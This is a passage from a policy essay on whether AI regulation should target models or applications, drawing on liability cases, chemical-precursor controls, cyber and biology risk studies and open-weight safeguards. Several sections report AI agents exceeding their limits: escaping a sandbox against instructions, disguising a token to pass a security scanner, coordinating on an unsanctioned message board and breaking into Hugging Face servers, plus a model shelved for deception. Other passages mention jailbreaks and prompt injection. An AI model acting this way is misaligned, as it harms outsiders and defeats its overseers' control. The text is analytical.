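The law professor Eric Goldman thought the ruling could be disastrous. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) suggested that it might make any company that supplies a model for someone else's product strictly liable, meaning liable even if it wasn't careless. Developers might then stop supplying models and offer only their own products, which is a milder version of what Ng predicted for motor makers.

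The order was narrower than Goldman feared, because it still required a defective component or substantial participation. But he had some reason to worry, since the judge treated providing computing power as evidence of participation, and every developer that sells API access provides it for its customers' apps.

No higher court will resolve this in the Garcia case. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several such cases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so her allegations never went to trial.

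### Dangerous ingredients

Governments can regulate a component through liability, but they also control some ingredients before anyone has used them to cause harm. Marcus made this point in reply to Ng in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, writing that explosives have both good and bad uses, but nobody lets companies make whatever they like and sell it to anyone.

Dangerous pathogens are an even clearer example. US laboratories must register with the government before possessing certain bacteria, viruses and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and the FBI screens anyone who will have access to them. These rules apply even to laboratories that only want to develop a vaccine.

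Defenders of the motor comparison can answer that these are narrow goods with few harmless uses, so restricting them does society little harm. Hardly anyone needs Ebola, whereas restricting AI would affect the millions of people who need it. This is a good answer for some of the explosives precursors (ingredients of home-made bombs) controlled by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019). According to the regulation, members of the public have no legitimate use for potassium chlorate and three related chemicals above certain concentrations.

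That is not a good answer for ammonium nitrate, which the same regulation covers. *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a page from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency (CISA), lists the chemical's main uses as fertiliser, first aid products such as cold packs, and explosives for mining and construction. Ammonium nitrate was also the main explosive in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

European governments regulated ammonium nitrate without giving it up as a fertiliser. According to the Port Authority's complaint, as Roth recounted it, Britain and Ireland limited the nitrate in fertiliser in the 1970s and required additives that made it harder to detonate. France required detonation tests for all ammonium nitrate fertiliser. These rules applied to the ingredient, whatever the buyer planned to do with it, and France's is quite similar to testing a model for dangerous capabilities before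 release. Peru went much further in 1992, after the Shining Path guerrillas had made many bombs with fertiliser, and banned sales of both ammonium nitrate and urea. Peru's ban is much closer than the European rules to the world without blenders that Ng warned about.

The current EU rules mostly govern who can buy the chemicals and at what strength. Members of the public can't have the restricted ones above a set concentration, unless their country offers a licence. Farmers count as professional users, however little land they have. Before selling to a business, sellers must ask for proof of identity and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. They must also report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

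A developer could run similar checks if it sells access to its model, but not if it publishes the weights. Ammonium nitrate is also easier to control than a model in some ways. A large bomb takes a lot of fertiliser, so an unusual order may stand out, and a buyer can't copy fertiliser as they could copy model weights.

Regulators can also often weaken a chemical without making it useless. When the European Union decides how to treat a precursor, it considers whether a lower concentration would still serve legitimate users while being much less useful for making explosives. The fertiliser case doesn't show whether developers can likewise remove a model's most dangerous abilities and keep the rest, because that is a technical question about models.

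Such controls do not always work, either. The EU regulation states that the 2013 law it replaced had not adequately kept precursors away from criminals. In the United States, Congress ordered controls on ammonium nitrate sales in its appropriations act for 2008. Officials proposed in 2011 to check buyers and sellers against a terrorist database, but CISA still describes the programme as "proposed".

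### What the comparison can prove

The motor comparison is a strong argument against making developers pay for every misuse of their models, and American courts have long accepted a similar argument for component makers. But the comparison does not show that the law should leave general-purpose models unregulated. Regulators already test aircraft engines, and European governments have controlled a fertiliser that farmers need, because each could contribute to a disaster in a way that an ordinary motor cannot.

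To rule out similar duties for AI, Ng would have to show that even the most capable models add little to what an attacker could already do. He tried to show this for bioweapons in 2023 with his point about laboratory work. That argument depends on evidence about models, which a comparison to motors can't provide.

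## Do dangerous capabilities come from the model or from its use?

Supporters of frontier AI bills answer Ng by arguing that some dangers exist once a developer has trained a model, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the year before California took up SB 1047. Some of the paper's 24 authors were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would have to obey any rules on frontier models.

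"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include letting a non-expert make a biological weapon and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks.

The definition leaves out narrow AI systems, even very dangerous ones. In one experiment, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted laws may suit such systems better, because the developer intended or at least foresaw the harm. Ng could agree with all of that. The dispute is about models whose capabilities developers can't list in advance.

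### Three reasons to start with the model

Anderljung and colleagues expect laws on applications to help but to miss some of the worst risks, partly because developers can't fully predict a new model's abilities. More computing power tends to improve a model's overall performance smoothly, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also keep finding abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step.

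The first person to exploit a new ability could be anyone, including a criminal, and criminals are much harder to regulate than hospitals. A law aimed at hospitals, power companies and other easily identified users may therefore miss the danger.

This point supports frontier AI bills less than it seems to, because if nobody can test for everything a model might do, a developer's tests before release can also miss a dangerous ability. Several of the paper's own examples also involve changes people make downstream, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to a search engine. The paper acknowledges this and calls for rules that apply throughout a model's life, including after release.

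Anderljung and colleagues also argue that developers struggle to make a released model safe. Attackers can use jailbreaks, or hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant may then follow as if they came from its owner. Ng agrees that safeguards are unreliable but concludes that the law shouldn't hold developers responsible for misuse. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the risk before release, and perhaps not release some models at all.

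Finally, abilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, which meant that far more people could misuse a model than build one. Thieves may copy a model's weights, or the developer may publish them. Competitors also catch up. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind seems to have had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later. Independent researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

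If a regulator waits for harmful products to appear, the dangerous capability may already have reached people the regulator has no power over. But because competitors can copy a capability quickly, a duty on one developer mostly delays its spread unless the law also covers those competitors, including foreign ones.

### Why one test can cover many products

Suppose 10,000 companies build products on the same model, including a recipe app, a homework tutor and a tax adviser. If the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, any of these products might explain it to a user who asks cleverly enough. The company that makes the recipe app employs no virologists and has no reason to check whether its product would do this.

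The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities once, before release. Because all 10,000 products run on the same weights, an ability found in that test could be present in any of them. Every copy of the weights also includes the refusals trained into them. Under a law that applied only to applications, thousands of companies would have to repeat the test, and most probably couldn't do it well.

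However, a deployer can give the model new tools or more training, which can add abilities the developer never tested. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The developer's filters and account monitoring protect only products that send their requests through the developer's computers. The virus test also doesn't measure whether the tax adviser gives correct advice. Testing the model makes most sense for dangers that are similar in every product.

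### When the same answer can help or harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people expect far too much from safeguards inside a model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that safety depends largely on the context in which someone uses a model, and that the model often has no access to that context.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might just say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never receives. A developer therefore couldn't stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

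They also argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Disinformation is even harder to prevent, because someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured has consented. But they added that refusing to generate any nudity is still a worthwhile trade-off, because it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails.

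That correction matters for frontier AI bills because it means a safeguard in the model can be worth having even when the model lacks the context to separate good uses from bad ones. Its value depends on how much harm it prevents and how many honest users lose something they need. Few people need detailed help making a dangerous virus more infectious, for example, so refusing it would deprive far fewer honest users than refusing all help with bioengineering.

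*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a blog post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. The two pieces agree more than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse isn't useless. Anderljung and colleagues had also already conceded that harm may depend "almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development".

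In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor still want the law to require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since developers profit from the good ones, but they see no legal way to enforce that duty.

People in this dispute often conflate three claims: that a model has a dangerous ability, that the ability adds to the risk people already face, and that the developer is best placed to reduce that risk. Someone could accept that a model knows a lot about viruses and still doubt that it helps terrorists, or accept that it helps hackers and still think that website owners should deal with the problem.

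### Does the model have the ability?

For hacking, the dangerous capability now clearly comes from the model. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, released an urgent patch for two flaws that let attackers take over a server without a password. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with finding a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Another firm, Wiz, independently found both of the patched flaws.

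According to Wiz's researchers, the flaws arise because PHP can leave damaged data behind when it hits a fatal error during a request, such as running out of memory. A later request can then reuse that data, which may let an attacker read passwords from the server's memory or run code on the server. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) used the flaws to take over WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular programs for running websites.

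The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Turning them into a working attack meant combining several of them and adapting the attack to each target's memory by trial and error. Tzadik and colleagues judged this to be at the limit of what human researchers could practically do. Using frontier models, they developed and adapted working attacks on several programs in hours.

Wiz sells security services, so it has a reason to stress how serious the flaws were. The researchers were experts, so their work shows that models made a very hard task practical for skilled people, not that a beginner could do it. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. But a model that can't complete an attack by itself may still help a skilled team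 a great deal.

Most of this ability seems to come from the general-purpose model rather than from specialisation. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that OpenAI's programme gave PHP access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts. But when the programme was announced, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, while the standard GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent.

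*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on written tests about planning biology experiments and working out why they failed. The study examined whether this ability helps people do laboratory work.

### Does the ability add to the risk?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, older software or other models. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none if a hundred videos explain it just as well. Marginal risk also depends on existing defences, because a new kind of scam email does little damage if spam filters catch it.

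Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers worked on a framework for measuring the risk that open models add. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but substantial risk of sexual images made without consent.

The PHP case suggests that the judgement about software flaws is out of date, at least for the best models. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of PHP's maintainers already knew about the bug. The difficulty of exploiting it had protected websites, and models greatly reduced that difficulty.

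Attackers soon used the flaws as well. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers with an AI-assisted attack. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) counts 24 firewalls. Attackers got encrypted passwords and two-step login secrets at a European government body, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs that they used AI agents.

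The attackers may not have needed AI, since any skilled hacker could study the patch once it was out to see what it fixed. The damage also seems to have been smaller than many people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of mass attacks, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

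The defenders also had a head start, because Calif found its flaw in August. Without AI, the bugs might have stayed in PHP for another decade, or a hostile government might have quietly found a way to use them. So models clearly added to what attackers could do, but nobody knows whether they made websites less safe overall. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI might end up helping defenders more than attackers, provided defenders could find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploited them.

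In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), Michael Leland of the security company Island says defenders have always relied on the gap between a flaw existing and someone being able to exploit it. He thinks this gap is closing rapidly.

The best public evidence on marginal risk in biology is the trial by Hong and colleagues. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

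The participants worked alone in a real laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had to measure tiny amounts of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that makes cells glow green, and measure RNA. Together these tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

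The main outcome was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
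| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the main results were inconclusive, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

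The models often got details wrong, such as DNA sequences and which materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

These results support Ng's 2023 claim that advice is not the hard part, but they don't show that models add no risk. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. On the other hand, the researchers simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain.

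The trial is also old by AI standards. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. They mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors with DNA sequences, which the participants had trouble with. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but it can't show whether the models of late 2026 would.

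### Is the developer best placed to reduce the risk?

Suppose someone gives a chatbot the source code of a program that thousands of websites use. They ask it to find any flaw that would let a stranger take control, and to write a short piece of code that demonstrates it.

Someone who maintains the program can use the demonstration to prove that the flaw is serious, then run it again after writing a patch to check that the patch works. An attacker can use the same demonstration to break into a website, and may have typed the same words to get it.

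A model that refused both would stop this attacker but leave the flaw in place for the next one, who might use a different model. If the model instead described the flaw without writing the demonstration, a skilled attacker could still work from the description, and the maintainer would lose the proof that the flaw was urgent.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model can't distinguish a maintainer from an attacker by the request alone. But the developer can collect information that the request doesn't contain, as OpenAI did when it limited its most capable cybersecurity model to verified defenders. A company that hosts a model can also review everything an account has done, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging one request at a time. Someone who asks for a demonstration and then tries it on 50 strangers' websites looks different from a maintainer.

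| Safeguard | Effect on the maintainer | Effect on the attacker | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all requests to find flaws | Loses the help | Loses the help, unless a jailbreak or another model works | Developer |
| Give the most capable model only to verified defenders | Gets help after an identity check | Needs a false or stolen identity | Developer or host |
| Monitor accounts over time | Very little | Risks losing the account or being reported | Host |
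| Install the patch | Has to write it first | The attack stops working | Website owners |
| Prosecute hacking | None | Risks prison, if caught | Government |

Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and only the developer decides who gets access first. Once other people have access, they can often do more than the developer. PHP is a useful comparison because it is also a shared component on which other people build products. Its maintainers could fix the underlying fault once for every website, which no website owner could have done alone. But each owner still had to install the patch, and Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

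Narayanan and Kapoor mention the legal principle of placing a duty on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, which fits this situation. In cybersecurity, that will often be several parties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This proposal suits OpenAI because it spreads the burden, but the PHP case supports it. Unlike the argument for regulating applications, it would give developers binding duties of their own.

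If models do add real risk in biology, the developer's ability to withhold help matters more there than in cybersecurity, because a website owner can install a patch quickly but a new vaccine takes much longer. However, the evidence for a large marginal risk is weaker in biology, and rules that made models refuse ordinary biology questions would hurt many students and researchers.

The evidence needed to justify a legal duty depends on what the duty requires. A law that stops a developer from releasing a model should rest on good evidence that the model would add serious risk, but a law that requires testing can rest on less, because testing is how people would get that evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that developers have little incentive to look hard for misuse they can't prevent, because finding it would force them to admit that they were releasing a model people could use for attacks.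 The two researchers want outsiders to lead the testing, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access or the law requires it to.

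## Can a model do harm before anyone builds a product on it?

Under the definition Ng gave the senators, an AI system that a company is still testing in its data centre is technology and not yet an application. A law that covered only applications in this sense would not apply to the system before its release. An inspector could ask how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, but not how the developer guards, tests or uses the model behind it.

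An unreleased model could still cause harm if someone stole its weights, its developer used it carelessly, or an agent did something during a test that nobody asked it to do.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and could remove its trained refusals. The danger depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had decided by 7 August that Astra might be this capable. A hypothetical theft in the nearly four weeks between then and the release might have given the thief much of that ability before any customer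 had it.

Laws against theft and hacking already apply to the thief, but they don't set a standard for how well a developer must guard its model's weights. SB 1047 would have required developers to have protections against theft in place before they began training.

### Use inside the company

Developers also use their own models for research and programming before customers get them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had asked it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a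 way out of its sandbox and then posting its method publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several used the method in record-setting entries. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The harm was trivial because the secret was only a trick for training small models. A leak of customer data, or of a serious software flaw, would have been much worse.

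In another case, the same model disguised a login token to get it past a security scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, so the company paused staff access. It then wrote new tests, added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time, and restored limited access.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face began as a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The results would help it decide what safeguards its models needed. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

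According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere. From 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in a shared service that supplied software packages. They also used the service as a message board to exchange passwords and divide up the work. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

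Most of the agents already had the correct answers. But some had read online that the test would also check how they got those answers, and shared this on the message board. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days on its premises examining what happened. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes a several-day hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

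It took OpenAI a while to make clear whether the models were products. OpenAI (2026) first described the main one as a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release it. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the status of each model:

| Model | Status in July 2026 | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
| A research prototype | Internal only, used by a few staff and never meant for release | Carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face |
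| GPT-5.6 Sol | On sale, but running in a test set-up with reduced safeguards | Repeated part of the attack and copied some private data to a public page |
| A relative of GPT-6 Astra | Internal only and not meant for release | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face |

So the main attacker was a model in testing that no customer would have used, and a duty that began at release would never have applied to it.

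The incident partly supports LeCun, who blamed badly designed sandboxes. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The company also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The model's surroundings clearly mattered a great deal, but they were a test environment and not a product, so a law on products would not have covered them.

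Opponents of frontier AI bills can fairly point out that OpenAI was running the kind of test those bills would require. A law that required companies to test for dangerous capabilities, but not to contain the tests, might cause more incidents like this one.

The damage was also limited. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, and nothing in its account comes close to what SB 1047 defined as critical harm. The incident is good evidence that an agent can harm outsiders during a test, but weaker evidence that such harm would be catastrophic.

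### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. In Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

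Ng's allies could cite this cancellation as proof that developers will hold back unsafe models without a law. It is decent evidence of how OpenAI behaves two months after an embarrassing incident, but much weaker evidence about a company with less money or a rival close behind. A company's staff may also keep using a model after its release is cancelled. If they used it to write code, it might exceed its instructions there too, and by Ng's definition it would probably still be technology rather than an application.

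OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it.

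### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the law to govern some of what happens inside developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors with access like that of employees
- "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement"
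- pacing the frontier of AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei called in June for mandatory tests for loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes a plan to make developers wait before using a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, though he said it may lengthen the wait. He doesn't think models can build their successors without people yet, but he thinks they could soon. METR had found earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

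Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each model and does no work on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would make each cycle about 8 percent longer. If AI cut the work to 20 days, the same wait would make the cycle 70 percent longer, and a 60-day wait would make it four times as long. The limit would have the most effect when AI was speeding up research the most. In practice the delay would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

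This is formally a rule about use, since it would forbid using the model for one purpose for a limited time. But the user would be the developer, and there would be no customer or product to regulate. The rule would also be hard to enforce. If an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in software that the company uses for all its training, someone has to decide whether that counts as improving the next model. Embedded evaluators might be able to check, but a regulator who saw only finished products could not.

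Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a law, because a voluntary wait costs it time that its rivals don't lose.

### What existing law already covers

Defenders of the applications argument can reply that a developer using its own model for coding or research is a user like any other. Howard already counts internal use as deployment, and OpenAI calls its staff's access to the long-running model "internal deployment". A law on AI agents with access to other people's networks could apply to both developers and their customers. Amodei's speed limit would then be a rule for one especially risky application.

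This is a good reply for research and coding, but it's harder to apply to testing. If a test also counts as an application, a law on applications can require developers to contain their tests. But then it regulates what companies do with unreleased general-purpose models, which is much of what Ng objects to in frontier AI bills. Even a law on testing might apply too late, since OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another in May, while the company was still training them. And no definition of use would require a developer to protect weights that it was only storing.

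Other replies rely on laws that weren't written for AI. Computer crime laws cover what a developer does internally, so a company that deliberately used an unreleased model to break into a competitor's systems would commit a crime. But hacking offences generally require that someone intended to gain access. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

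Negligence law fits an accident better, because the victim doesn't have to show intent. Hugging Face would have had plenty of evidence for a negligence claim. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but they advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

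But a negligence claim needs a victim who has suffered a loss and wants to sue. Hugging Face instead worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined its programme that gives defenders access to advanced cybersecurity models. If the two never go to court, no judge will decide what precautions OpenAI should have taken. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was just as useful a warning, but it had no outside victim. The threat of damages may still make developers more careful, though it has the usual limits of penalties that come after harm.

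Workplace safety law imposes duties before anyone is hurt, and Ng cited it as a good example of how to scale duties to a company's size. It would be relevant if an experiment put a developer's staff in physical danger. But its main purpose is to protect workers, and Hugging Face's data belonged to people who had never worked for OpenAI.

These laws impose no general duty to test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities or to tell the government what went wrong. In the July incident, Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were soon demanding more details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published one on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure. The report was detailed and often unflattering, but the company had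 largely decided for itself what to publish and when.

A frontier AI bill can set a deadline for reporting safety incidents, as SB 1047 did with its 72-hour limit. SB 53 now places some duties on internal use. Ng's proposed transparency law probably wouldn't have helped, because he aimed it at services with large audiences and the prototype had only a few users, all at OpenAI.

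## What can laws on use still do once a model's weights are public?

A law against harmful use is easiest to enforce when a company runs the model for its users. If a criminal asks ChatGPT for help with an attack, OpenAI can block the request, close the account and give the police its records. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, nobody else sees what he asks. The attack is just as illegal, but the police probably won't hear of it until it has happened.

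### Which controls survive a download

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model or to withdraw it. Each control fares differently:

| Control | Model sold as a service | Downloaded copy |
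|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can't alter them, though a jailbreak may get past them | Come with the weights, but the user can train them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to everyone | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds new ones |
| Account monitoring | The developer can review what a customer has done over weeks | Gone |
| Suspension | The developer can close the account | Gone, because there is no account |
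| Correction after release | The developer can fix a weakness for every user at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies still work |

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and in recent open models they have been weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it agreed. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

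Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did little better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their results partly reflect how little effort Z.ai put into safeguards. A more careful developer could train firmer refusals, but anyone with the weights could still remove them.

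### Who the law can still reach

Most people who use open-weight models do so openly. A hospital that downloads a model and builds a diagnostic tool has to meet the same medical rules as a hospital that rents one, and its patients know whom to sue. For businesses like this, the argument for regulating applications holds equally well whether or not the weights are public.

Many other people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs the model and sells access to it. The host can filter requests and watch accounts much as a developer can. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring hosts to monitor and report misuse.

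Criminals can avoid such hosts by running a model privately, but a large model needs powerful hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. An attacker would probably have to rent machines, and a company that rents out bare machines generally doesn't see what its customers type into the software they run.

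In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe predicts that criminals will sell one another access to open-weight models in an underground market, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. A duty on hosts would still hinder careless criminals, but careful ones could use that market instead.

Price won't stop attackers either. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 stalled around the eleventh of the attack's 32 steps, and the network had no active defenders, so a cheap attempt was still far from a successful attack on a well-guarded company.

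In July 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill covers only models that a company hosts, because nobody can build a kill switch for weights on other people's computers. SB 1047's shutdown duty didn't cover those copies either.

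### Can a safeguard survive someone who wants to remove it?

A model has usually learned the dangerous material before developers train it to refuse requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a little further training can undo the refusals, much as it changed Qwen 2's political answers in Howard's example.

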